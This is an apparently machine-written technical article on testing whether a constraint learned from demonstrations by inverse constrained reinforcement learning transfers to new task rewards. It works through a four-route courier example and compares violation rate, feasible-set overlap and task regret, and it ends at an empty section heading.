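# Testing whether a learned constraint is separate from the task by giving it a new reward

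## Constraints, rewards and learning both from demonstrations

A robot that learns from demonstrations infers how to behave by watching someone do a job. Some of what it infers applies only to that job, while the rest consists of rules that should hold on any job. Giving the robot a different task tests whether it keeps to the rules and still does the new task well. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Owners easily forget to state such a rule because a human helper would take it for granted.

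The *task reward* is the function that scores how well the agent does its task, and it changes from task to task. A *constraint* is a rule that should hold whatever the task. A *separation* splits the explanation of the demonstrations into these two parts. A *transfer test* checks the separation. The tester keeps the learned constraint and either replaces the training reward (the task reward behind the demonstrations) with a new one or changes the environment, then trains a new policy and measures its behaviour. The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward.

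### The constrained decision problem

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a *state* $s$, such as a position on a map, and takes an *action* $a$. It receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$, whatever happened earlier. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* of a policy is the reward it collects on average over a whole run:

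$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a threshold $\epsilon$. With $J_c(\pi)$ for the same sum taken over costs, the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le\epsilon .$$

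The *feasible set* consists of all policies that meet the condition. A problem may have several costs, each with its own threshold, and a feasible policy must satisfy all of them.

The threshold determines how strict the rule is. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy". A hard constraint applies this limit to every run, while a soft constraint applies it only to the average, so some runs may use four units if others use two. In the notation above, with costs that are never negative, a positive threshold makes the constraint soft, and a threshold of zero makes it hard because the policy may never take an action that carries a cost.

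### Occupancy measures

A policy is a complicated object, but return and cost depend on it only through how often it visits each pair of state and action. The *occupancy measure* records exactly that:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,P_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

The expected reward at step $t$ is the sum, over all pairs, of the pair's reward times the probability of being at that pair. Discounting these sums, adding them up over time and changing the order of summation gives

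$$J_r(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad J_c(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

If a robot crosses a wet floor an average of 0.3 times per run, after discounting, and each crossing has a cost of 2, the crossings add 0.6 to its total cost. Doubling the discounted number of crossings would double that to 1.2. Return and cost are therefore linear in the occupancy measure, but generally not in the policy's action probabilities.

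With finitely many states and actions, the constrained problem is thus a linear program, the maximisation of a linear function under linear conditions. The feasible set is also convex, so any mixture of safe policies is safe. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) base their method on this fact in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. They treat the demonstrations as corner points and allow any new policy within the region those points span.

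### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single number and have no place for a side condition. The Lagrangian moves the condition into the objective, with a weight $\lambda\ge 0$ called the multiplier:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-\epsilon\big)$$

The constrained problem is equivalent to finding the policy that maximises the minimum of $L$ over all multipliers $\lambda$. If a policy exceeds the threshold, the bracket is positive, so $L$ falls without limit as $\lambda$ grows. If the policy stays below the threshold, $L$ is smallest at $\lambda=0$, where it equals the return.

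Because return is linear in the reward, for a fixed multiplier $\lambda$ the difference $J_r(\pi)-\lambda J_c(\pi)$ is the return under the single reward $r-\lambda c$, which any standard algorithm can maximise. Kim and colleagues use this in their inner training loop. They start with $\lambda=0$, train a policy on $r-\lambda c$, and measure its cost. They then raise $\lambda$ if the cost is above the threshold or lower it if the cost is below, in proportion to the gap, and never let it fall below zero.

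The calculation thus produces the multiplier, whose value depends on the task reward. A forbidden shortcut that earns more reward needs a larger multiplier to offset it. A designer can instead choose a fixed weight by hand and subtract the weighted cost from the reward as a *penalty*. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) object in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that no straightforward relation links such a weight to the finished policy's cost, and that tuning the weight can be as hard as solving the learning problem.

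They also proved that searching over multipliers on the outside and policies on the inside gives the same optimal value as the reverse order. The proof requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that strictly satisfies the constraint (Slater's condition). No policy can strictly satisfy a hard constraint, since cost cannot fall below zero. With finitely many states and actions, the two orders still give the same value, because the problem is a linear program with a finite optimum.

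The optimal multiplier alone still does not determine which policy to use. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows this with an agent that starts on the left or the right, and only its first step counts. On the left it can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 under the task reward and −1 under a second reward. Starting on the right earns 1 under both. The constraint is that the second reward must average at least zero. If four runs in five start on the left, the best permitted policy moves right in a quarter of those runs. The optimal multiplier is 1, so moving earns 1 − 1 = 0 under the merged reward, the same as staying. A policy that always moves is therefore just as good under the merged reward, but it breaks the constraint. Kim and colleagues return an even mixture of the policies from all rounds, which can reach the right proportion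 where a single policy may not.

### Learning backwards from behaviour

So far the reward and the cost were known, and the policy had to be learned. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward from behaviour. Kalman posed the problem for control systems in 1964, and Ng and Russell brought it to Markov decision processes in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In many later methods, the learner repeatedly proposes a reward, trains a policy to maximise it, compares that policy with the demonstrator, and revises the reward so that the demonstrator's behaviour scores higher than the policy's. A difficulty from the start has been that many rewards fit the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour.

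The loop ends with one function that mixes the goal with the rules. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most rewards have the form "do this task while not doing these other things", and that the task is often easy to write down. They therefore fix the reward for the task and learn only the prohibitions. In their illustration, an agent earns more the sooner it reaches a goal across a river. A lion occupies the lower bridge, so the demonstrator takes the longer route over the upper one. The simulator in which the agent trains has no lion, but the longer route earns less under the known reward, so the learner infers that something rules out the lower bridge.

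Inverse constrained reinforcement learning, also called inverse constraint learning, turns this inference into a procedure:

1. Propose a constraint, often an empty one to begin with.
2. Train a policy that maximises the known reward under that constraint.
3. Compare where this policy goes with where the demonstrator went.
4. Raise the cost of what only the trained policy does, keep the demonstrator's own cost within the threshold, and return to step 2.

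*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the loop with a small grid. The first policy goes straight to the goal, while the demonstrator took a detour. The learner marks part of the straight path as forbidden and trains a new policy, which finds another shortcut that the demonstrator did not use. The learner then forbids part of that shortcut too, and repeats the process until the policy's path matches the demonstrator's.

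Methods differ mainly in how they revise the constraint. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) assume that the probability of a demonstrator choosing a trajectory (a run of states and actions) rises exponentially with its reward. They add one constraint at a time, choosing the one that rules out the most probable trajectories without ruling out any demonstration. This requires a finite list of candidates. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network that estimates whether an action is allowed, so the approach could handle continuous movement. The network's outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1, so every action counts as at least a slight violation, and no policy could satisfy a limit on violations of exactly zero. In training they set the limit slightly above zero.

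Gaurav and colleagues keep every policy trained so far in a collection $\Pi$ and choose the next cost function by

$$\max_c\;\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;J_c(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_E)\le\epsilon,$$

where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. The new cost function makes even the cheapest policy in the collection as expensive as possible, while the demonstrator stays within the threshold. If only one policy achieves the demonstrator's return, the procedure provably ends with a policy that produces the demonstrator's trajectories. The version they ran replaces the minimum with a weighted mixture of the policies. It loses the proof, though it still converged in their experiments.

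Kim and colleagues also prove that if the true constraint is among the candidates, enough rounds yield a learned constraint under which the trained policy earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and incurs at most slightly more true cost. This single-task theorem applies only to the reward used in training, not to a new one.

### What the learner has to know beforehand

Nearly all of these methods take the task reward as given because, as Gaurav and colleagues explain, it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether someone is obeying a constraint, pursuing a reward, or both. Fixing the reward removes one of the two unknowns. The reward doesn't have to be specified by hand. Scobee and Sastry, for example, learned a reward from people walking across an empty space, then used it to detect an obstacle from later walks around it.

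Control engineers study the same problem under the name constrained inverse optimal control, and they usually assume even more. They start from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which hold at the optimum of a constrained problem and require that the gradient of the Lagrangian be zero and that a multiplier be positive only where its constraint is tight. They insert a demonstration into these conditions and solve for the constraint's unknown parameters. This takes few demonstrations, but it normally requires knowing the equations of motion and the general shape of the constraint. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) drop both requirements in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. They fit a model of the motion to the demonstrations and use it to simulate nearby trajectories with higher reward. The demonstrator didn't take these trajectories,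 so the method counts them as evidence of what the constraint forbids.

Critics object most to the assumption that the reward is known. Drivers share traffic rules but differ in destination and temperament, and nobody knows each driver's reward function. The method of Lindner and colleagues needs no rewards, only safe demonstrations. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, estimate the rewards together with the constraint. Their algorithm sorts unlabelled trajectories into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward to each group, and looks for forbidden states that all the groups share.

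| Approach | Known beforehand | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Environment model or simulator | One reward |
| Scobee and Sastry | Task reward, environment model | Set of forbidden states, actions or features |
| Anwar and colleagues; Gaurav and colleagues | Task reward, simulator, threshold | Cost function |
| Zhang and colleagues, main method | Task reward | Model of the motion, cost function |
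| Lindner and colleagues | Features that determine the costs | Region of safe policies |
| Shah and colleagues | Environment model, reward features | Reward for each group, shared forbidden states |

Some methods learn safe behaviour without producing a constraint. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) observe the rewards but not the costs, and train a policy whose action-value estimates combine task reward with an assessment of whether the state is safe. They do not try to recover the cost function, so a tester has no learned constraint to transfer to another task.

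### A courier with four routes

In a transfer test small enough to work through by hand, a courier robot chooses one of four routes for a delivery: ward, corridor, bay or yard. The true constraint forbids the ward and the yard.

| Route | Training reward | True constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Ward | 10 | Forbidden |
| Corridor | 7 | Allowed |
| Bay | 3 | Allowed |
| Yard | 2 | Forbidden |

This example is a constrained Markov decision process with one state, four actions and a single step. A policy is four probabilities that add up to one, and these are also its occupancy measure. The true cost is 1 for the ward and the yard and 0 for the corridor and the bay. The threshold is zero, so the constraint is hard, and the feasible set is every policy that uses only the corridor and the bay.

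An agent with no constraint would go through the ward and earn 10. The demonstrator goes through the corridor and earns 7, the highest reward of any allowed route. The learner has the training rewards and a record of deliveries through the corridor, but not the last column of the table.

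## Why a new reward can expose a wrong separation

The courier's trip through the corridor fits many constraints. Four candidates are enough to show how the transfer test works:

1. The *ward penalty* subtracts 4 from the reward for the ward and forbids nothing.
2. The *ward ban* forbids the ward and allows the other three routes.
3. The *corridor-only rule* forbids every route except the corridor.
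4. The *true rule* forbids the ward and the yard.

Under the training reward, the penalty cuts the ward's value from 10 to 6, so the corridor is the best option at 7. The corridor is also best under the ward ban, which removes the ward. The corridor-only rule allows nothing else, and under the true rule the corridor scores 7 to the bay's 3. A courier trained with any of the four therefore takes the demonstrator's route every time. Watching more deliveries under the same reward would not distinguish the candidates, since all four predict the same trips.

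### Three new rewards for the courier

Now the deliveries change, and with them the value of each route. The courier trains again with each of the four candidates:

| New reward (ward, corridor, bay, yard) | Ward penalty | Ward ban | Corridor-only rule | True rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 7, 3, 2 | Ward (forbidden) | Corridor | Corridor | Corridor |
| 6, 2, 9, 4 | Bay | Bay | Corridor (earns 2 instead of 9) | Bay |
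| 1, 4, 3, 8 | Yard (forbidden) | Yard (forbidden) | Corridor | Corridor |

With the first reward, the ward is worth 12, or 8 after the penalty, which still beats the corridor's 7. Only the courier with the ward penalty makes a mistake, by going through the ward. With the second reward, the bay is the best route. The corridor-only courier breaks no rule, but it earns 2 when it could safely have earned 9. Kim and colleagues warn that constraint learning typically produces rules like this one, which forbid whatever the expert did not do. With the third reward, the yard, which had the lowest reward during training, has the highest. Neither the ward penalty nor the ward ban covers the yard, so the couriers with those rules both go there.

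None of these three rewards exposes all three wrong candidates, but a reward of 1, 3, 4 and 8 does. With it, the ward penalty and the ward ban lead the courier to the yard, the corridor-only rule leads to the corridor, and the true rule leads to the bay. This reward would still miss a fifth candidate, which bans the yard and puts a penalty of 4 on the ward, because the courier would correctly take the bay. Revealing that the penalty is too weak requires a reward like 12, 7, 3 and 2.

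### The argument and the objections to it

The reasoning behind the test has three steps:

1. Many pairs of task reward and constraint explain the same demonstrations, so matching the demonstrator does not show that the learner has found the right pair.
2. A correct constraint gives the right policy beside any task reward. The right policy is safe, and no other safe policy earns more.
3. If training with the learned constraint and a new reward gives a wrong policy, the learned constraint is therefore wrong.

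On the old task, a mistake in a learned reward can cancel a mistake in the constraint. Even when the learner knows the reward, a mistake in the constraint may have no effect, as with the yard, where the reward was too low to attract anyone. Because the tester supplies the new reward, the constraint is the only learned part left. The new reward also makes different routes worth taking.

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, call constraint learning ill-posed because several reward-and-constraint pairs can make the same behaviour optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, under two conditions, a constrained task has the same solution as an unconstrained task with the reward $r-\lambda c$, for the right $\lambda$.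 The conditions are that the objective includes a term that makes the best policy unique, such as a bonus for randomness, and that some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. When they hold, demonstrations on that one task can't show whether the demonstrator obeys a rule or merely dislikes what the rule forbids.

Giving the learner the reward reduces this ambiguity, and so does a preference for simple constraints. Anwar and colleagues, for instance, add a term to their training objective that favours the fewest prohibitions that can explain the demonstrations. Neither measure prevents the error in the courier example, because the learner already had its training reward and the smallest set of bans that explains the use of the corridor is the ward ban, which leads to the yard under the third reward.

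A correct constraint works with any reward because, by definition, the feasible set of a constrained problem does not depend on the reward. Real rules can have exceptions tied to the task. A hospital might close the ward to parcels but open it to blood samples, so no fixed list of forbidden routes is correct for every delivery. If the state records what the courier is carrying, the constraint can forbid taking parcels, but not blood samples, through the ward, and it then holds for any reward. If the learner has no such feature, a failed test still correctly shows that what it learned depends on the task.

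Training also has to enforce the constraint separately instead of merging its cost into the reward. In the earlier example of an agent that starts on the left or the right, merging them can leave an unsafe policy tied with a safe one, even when the cost is correct and the multiplier is optimal.

The weakest step in practice is inferring a wrong constraint from a wrong policy, because training algorithms do not always find the best policy. In a driving simulator, Lindner and colleagues sometimes found no policy inside the learned safe set when that set was small. They then used a default controller that waits in front of the intersection and earns no reward. A tester who saw only the return might blame the constraint for a failure of the search.

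In small environments, a tester can avoid the problem by solving for the best policy exactly. In larger ones, they can train a comparison policy with the same algorithm, the new reward and the true constraint. If that policy fails too, the learned constraint may not be at fault. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a case in a highway simulator, though on the original task. In some scenarios the car already broke the benchmark's limits in its starting state, so even an agent trained with the true constraints could not avoid violating them.

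Success under a new reward does not show that the separation is correct. In the courier example, each wrong candidate passes under at least one of the three rewards.

### What all rewards together would settle

With finitely many states and actions, a tester who could try every possible reward would recover the feasible set exactly. The reasoning uses occupancy measures. As Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour set out, a table of non-negative numbers $\mu(s,a)$ is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it satisfies one balance equation for every state $s'$:

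$$\sum_a \mu(s',a)=\nu_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a)$$

Here $\nu_0(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving there after action $a$ in state $s$. Visits to a state equal starts in it plus discounted arrivals. The limit on total cost adds one more linear condition. In terms of occupancy measures, the feasible set $\mathcal F$ is therefore a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces, so it is both convex and closed.

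The *support function* of $\mathcal F$ assigns to each reward the best return that any safe policy can earn under it:

$$h_{\mathcal F}(r)=\max_{\mu\in\mathcal F}\;\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

A closed convex set's support function determines the set, by a standard theorem of convex geometry. So if the learned feasible set $\hat{\mathcal F}$ gives the same best return as $\mathcal F$ under every reward, the two sets are identical.

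The proof turns any difference between the sets into a reward that reveals it. Suppose the learned constraint allows a policy whose occupancy measure $\hat\mu$ lies outside $\mathcal F$. Because $\mathcal F$ is closed and convex, a flat surface separates it from $\hat\mu$, which means that there are numbers $r(s,a)$ with

$$\sum_{s,a}\hat\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)>h_{\mathcal F}(r).$$

These numbers form a reward function. Under that reward, some policy allowed by the learned constraint earns more than any safe policy can, so the best allowed policy must break the true constraint. If the learned constraint forbids some safe policy, repeating the step with the two sets swapped gives a reward under which the trained policy earns less than the best safe one.

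In the courier example, the feasible set is a line segment with "always corridor" at one end and "always bay" at the other. The corridor-only rule allows only the point at the corridor end. The ward ban allows a triangle, with the yard as its third corner. Under the training reward, the best return is 7 on all three sets. With reward values 6, 2, 9, 4, the best return is 2 on the point and 9 on the segment and the triangle. With 1, 4, 3, 8, it is 8 on the triangle and 4 on the point and the segment.

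The ward penalty does not correspond to any such set. Doubling every reward never changes the best policy within a fixed set, but with the penalty, doubling the training reward makes the ward worth 20 − 4 = 16 against the corridor's 14, so the best policy switches from the corridor to the ward. To expose a penalty, the tester has to vary the size of the rewards as well as their proportions.

In general, passing tests with a finite number of rewards does not prove that a learned constraint is correct. A learned set that contains only the best safe policy for each reward tried, plus mixtures of those policies, would pass every test but might still forbid most safe policies. If the tester knows that the true and learned constraints are both outright bans, and there are few states and actions, testing each state-action pair with a reward for that pair alone shows which pairs each constraint allows.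 But the boundary of a soft constraint can run in any direction, so no finite list of rewards fixed in advance covers every possibility.

A tester who knows the true set could in principle choose rewards to test each of its faces and corners. Lindner and colleagues put the number of corners on the order of $n^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$ for $n$ constraints over $d$ features, or about 100,000 for ten constraints and ten features, so the tester has to judge how many rewards to try.

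### Matching the demonstrator, or comparing the rules

A simpler check compares the trained policy with the demonstrator on the old task. It shows whether a reward and a constraint together reproduce the behaviour, but not whether they are separated correctly. All four courier candidates pass this check perfectly.

When researchers know the true constraint, they can also compare the learned one with it directly. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, computed the error between the learned and true maps of forbidden cells. This kind of comparison can count differences that have no effect on behaviour. If a learned cost function and its threshold are both exactly twice the true ones, the two constraints allow the same policies. A ban on a room that nobody can enter has no effect on behaviour either. But one wrong cell among thousands barely changes the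 average error, even though it may open a forbidden shortcut on many tasks if it is a doorway.

The transfer test scores the resulting behaviour with measures such as violation rate and task regret. Someone still has to recognise violations, but a person watching the new policy can do this without a complete written rule.

### Where the test comes from

Chou and colleagues also posed the problem of learning one constraint shared across tasks, such as an autonomous car's need to avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. They objected to writing such a rule as a penalty in the reward, because it is then unclear whether the demonstrator made a movement to avoid the penalty or to do the task better. They therefore assumed that the learner knows each task's objective. If a demonstration is optimal, any trajectory that scores better than it while respecting the known limits must break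 the unknown rule. They sampled such trajectories and looked for a set of forbidden cells that every sampled trajectory enters and no demonstration does.

In one example, the agent had to take the shortest safe path from a start to a goal on a grid of 5 by 5 cells with a U-shaped forbidden area. At the outset $2^{25}$ maps are possible, about 34 million. Chou and colleagues counted how many remained after each demonstration:

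| Evidence used | 1 demonstration | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Demonstrations and better-scoring trajectories | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

No further task of this kind could distinguish the last three maps, because none has a shorter path through only one of the two doubtful cells. A reward outside this narrow family, such as one for visiting one of those cells, could distinguish them if the agent can reach that cell without crossing the other.

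Chou and colleagues needed the equations of motion to generate the better-scoring trajectories. Zhang and colleagues still rely on such trajectories but don't need the equations to generate them.

Anwar and colleagues took the step of training new agents with a constraint learned from another. The original agent was the Ant, a simulated walking robot with 113 state variables, which earns more the farther it moves from its starting point. Walking backwards is easier for it than walking forwards, and the true constraint forbade all positions more than 3 units behind the start. The researchers learned this constraint from demonstrations and then used it to train two other agents:

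- The Point robot has a different body and earns reward for moving counter-clockwise in a circle, 10 units from the origin. A full circle would cross the forbidden region.
- The broken Ant keeps the Ant's reward, but two of its legs do not work.

For comparison, they tested two other ways to learn the constraint. One was a plain classifier trained to tell demonstrations from an unconstrained agent's trajectories. The other adapted GAIL, an imitation method in which a network learns to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from the agent's. The adapted version adds the logarithm of the network's output to the known task reward.

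On the original tasks, the GAIL variant and the researchers' own method both reached the expert's level, while the classifier did much worse. On the two new agents, only the researchers' method reached that level. The GAIL variant and the classifier earned less than an agent trained with no constraint, even though that agent's episodes ended as soon as it broke the rule. Neither method broke the rule, which suggests that both had forbidden too much. The GAIL variant's performance on the original tasks had shown no sign of this.

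The experiment does not isolate the effect of a new reward. Both the body and the reward changed for the Point robot, and only the body changed for the broken Ant. The Point robot lacks most of the Ant's state variables, so the researchers relearned the constraint from the Ant's two position coordinates before transferring it. This limited the learner to rules about position, which ruled out many wrong separations.

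Baert and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten runs per method instead of five. Their own method did slightly better than that of Anwar and colleagues, and far better than the GAIL variant, in both reward and violations. Transfer exposed a fault in the GAIL variant in both studies, but the variant was too cautious in the earlier one and broke the constraint in this one.

Later work uses the test in several forms. *ILCL* (2025) moves learned constraints into randomly generated environments and trains a policy in each. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse, keeping the learned reward and changing the environment's dynamics. It scores a reward by its largest shortfall in return across a family of environments. Here too, demonstrations from one environment leave the reward ambiguous, but demonstrations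 from two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity.

Lindner and colleagues changed the reward and the environment separately. They used 10 by 10 grids in which constraints limited how often the agent could visit certain cells. In one condition, they drew new goals and kept the grid's dynamics. In another, the agent's moves were random a fifth of the time during learning and reliable in the test. One of their baselines learned no constraint. It stored the demonstrators' policies and replayed whichever scored best under the new reward. This baseline was as safe as their own method and earned as much reward when the goals were new, but it became unsafe when the dynamics changed.

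## Violation rate, feasible-set overlap and task regret

Lindner and colleagues judged the replay baseline by how much reward it earned and by how much it broke the constraints. A transfer test needs both kinds of measure. The *violation rate* is how often the new policy breaks the true constraint, and *task regret* is how much less reward it earns than the best safe policy. A third measure, *feasible-set overlap*, compares what the learned and true constraints allow, without training a policy.

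A tester can compute regret and overlap exactly only if they know the true constraint. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) note in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the exact rules human drivers follow are unknown. They therefore added their own constraints to simulated robots and highway traffic, and trained expert agents to obey them.

### Violation rate

Suppose the tester runs the new policy for $N$ episodes. Episode $i$ lasts $T_i$ steps, and the policy breaks the true constraint in $k_i$ of them. The rate per step and the rate per episode are

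$$v_{\text{step}}=\frac{\sum_i k_i}{\sum_i T_i},\qquad v_{\text{episode}}=\frac{\text{number of episodes with } k_i>0}{N}.$$

Jang and colleagues use the rate per step, and the benchmark of Liu and colleagues uses the rate per episode, in which one bad step counts as much as a hundred. If all episodes have the same length $T$, then

$$v_{\text{step}}\;\le\; v_{\text{episode}}\;\le\; T\,v_{\text{step}},$$

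because an episode that breaks the rule contains between 1 and $T$ violating steps. The gap can be enormous. Zhang and colleagues count violating steps in episodes of 1,000 steps. On a four-legged robot with a limit on how fast certain joints may turn, their method averaged 15.3, or about 1.5% of steps. The share of episodes with a violation could be anything from 1.5% to 100%.

The choice of violation rate depends on the harm. One collision can ruin a whole run, but the time spent above a speed limit matters more than whether the robot ever exceeded it. The per-step rate also depends on how long the robot idles. A robot that spends 5 of its 50 steps in a forbidden area has a rate of 10%, but if it then waits at the goal for another 450 steps, the rate drops to 1%.

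Neither rate reflects how badly the policy breaks the rule. Measures of severity include the average total cost of an episode, which Papadopoulos and Vouros report, and the excess over the threshold, $\max(0,\,J_c(\pi)-\epsilon)$. The excess also suits soft constraints. For example, under an average limit of three units of energy, a demonstrator who alternates between four and two has an excess of zero.

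### Feasible-set overlap

Even the courier has infinitely many policies, so researchers usually compare forbidden states instead of feasible sets. If $U$ is the truly forbidden region and $\hat U$ the learned one, then

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|U\cap\hat U|}{|U\cup\hat U|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|U\cap\hat U|}{|\hat U|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|U\cap\hat U|}{|U|}.$$

IoU stands for intersection over union. Low precision means that the learned constraint forbids much that is safe, and low recall means that it allows much that is not. The three are related by

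$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}}=\frac{1}{\text{precision}}+\frac{1}{\text{recall}}-1,$$

so the IoU falls with either error and does not show which one occurred.

This matters because only one of the two errors is dangerous. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, taught a simulated robot arm to keep its tip away from tall cylinders. In one version, recall was 99.9% but precision was only 42.1%, which gives an IoU of 0.42. More than half of the space marked as forbidden was safe, yet the arm broke the true constraint in only 0.15% of steps. In another experiment, they taught the arm a speed limit. The IoU was much better, at 0.87, but the arm broke the limit in 3.47% of steps.

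A neural network outputs a score for each state, so someone has to choose a threshold at which a state counts as forbidden. Peng and Billard use 0.5. Zhang and colleagues compare methods whose scores have different scales, so for each method they mark the highest-scoring 15% of positions on the map as forbidden. This makes the methods comparable, but it hides over-caution because every learned region has the same area. It also limits the IoU, so if the true region covers 10% of the map, even a perfect ranking of positions has an IoU of only 2/3.

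IoU can differ greatly depending on whether it is computed over allowed or forbidden states. If 5 of 100 cells are forbidden and the learner forbids none, the IoU is 0.95 for the allowed cells and 0 for the forbidden cells.

For the sets of policies themselves, a ratio of volumes often fails. The courier's true feasible set is a line segment, which has no area inside the ward ban's triangle, so the ratio would be zero. The Hausdorff distance avoids this problem. With policies written as occupancy measures, it is

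$$d_H(\mathcal F,\hat{\mathcal F})=\max\Big\{\max_{\mu\in\mathcal F}\min_{\nu\in\hat{\mathcal F}}\|\mu-\nu\|,\;\max_{\nu\in\hat{\mathcal F}}\min_{\mu\in\mathcal F}\|\mu-\nu\|\Big\}.$$

The distance between the two sets is how far the most distant point in either set lies from the other set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) notes that this value depends directly on how one measures the distance between two points.

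Theoretical papers often apply the same distance to a different object. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024), for example, measures it between the true and estimated sets of reward functions that explain an expert's behaviour. It calls these sets "feasible", although they contain functions, not policies. The counterpart in constraint learning is the set of cost functions that explain the behaviour. A learner could recover this set exactly, at a distance of zero, by listing every constraint that fits the courier's trips through the corridor, and still not know whether the true rule forbids the yard.

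### Task regret

Lindner and colleagues define regret for a new reward $r$ as the best return in the true feasible set minus the best return in the learned one:

$$R(r,\hat{\mathcal F})=\max_{\pi\in\mathcal F}J_r(\pi)-\max_{\pi\in\hat{\mathcal F}}J_r(\pi)=h_{\mathcal F}(r)-h_{\hat{\mathcal F}}(r)$$

In practice, the second term is the return of the policy the tester trained, which may be lower than the best return the learned constraint allows.

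Lindner and colleagues' learned region always lies inside the true set, so its regret cannot be negative, and they prove that the average regret shrinks towards zero as demonstrations accumulate. Most other methods have no such guarantee, and their regret can be negative if the learned constraint allows a forbidden shortcut. In their grid experiments, Lindner and colleagues scale returns so that the best safe policy scores 1, and they treat any higher score as a sign of a violation.

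A policy with zero regret can still be unsafe. Suppose the courier learns to avoid the ward and the bay, and the new reward is 1 for the ward, 3 for the corridor and 6 each for the bay and the yard. The courier goes through the forbidden yard and earns 6. It could have earned the same amount safely through the bay, so its regret is zero.

This ambiguity does not arise when only a reward is learned and there is no constraint. The shortfall that Villin and colleagues measure is never negative, because their reference policy is the best of all policies, not just the best of the safe ones.

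### The courier's candidates, scored

Under the courier's first three new rewards, the best safe returns are 7, 9 and 4. The courier with the ward penalty earned 12, 9 and 8, which gives regrets of −5, 0 and −4. These returns exclude penalties because regret uses only the new task reward.

| Candidate | Violation rate | Overlap of allowed routes | Overlap of forbidden routes | Average regret | Largest regret |
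|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward penalty | 2/3 | 1/2 or 2/3 | 0 or 1/2 | −3 | 0 |
| Ward ban | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | −1.33 | 0 |
| Corridor-only rule | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2.33 | 7 |
| True rule | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both overlap columns use IoU. The ward penalty has two values in each column because it does not completely forbid any route. The first value is the overlap when every route counts as allowed, and the second is the overlap when the penalty counts as a ban on the ward.

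The ward penalty ranks first on average regret alone, and the true rule ranks third. The penalty ranks first because the courier takes forbidden, high-reward routes under it. Leaving out the unsafe deliveries doesn't solve this, because the ward penalty would then be scored only on its trip through the bay, which has zero regret, and would tie with the true rule.

Overlap can rank a rule that leads to a violation above one that never does. The ward ban sends the courier into the yard, but its overlap of allowed routes is 2/3. The corridor-only rule never leads to a violation, and its overlap is only 1/2. Computing the overlap of forbidden routes instead reverses the order. Both versions combine two mistakes, wrongly forbidding the bay and wrongly allowing the yard, without accounting for which is worse.

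Liu and colleagues combine safety and reward in a single number, the reward an agent collects before its first violation. A forbidden trip then earns the courier nothing, and the averages become 3 for the ward penalty, 5.33 for the ward ban, 4.33 for the corridor-only rule and 6.67 for the true rule. The true rule now correctly ranks first. But the ward ban still scores higher than the corridor-only rule, so a reader who saw only this number would choose a constraint that is unsafe one time in three over one that is always safe.

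### How regret and overlap are connected

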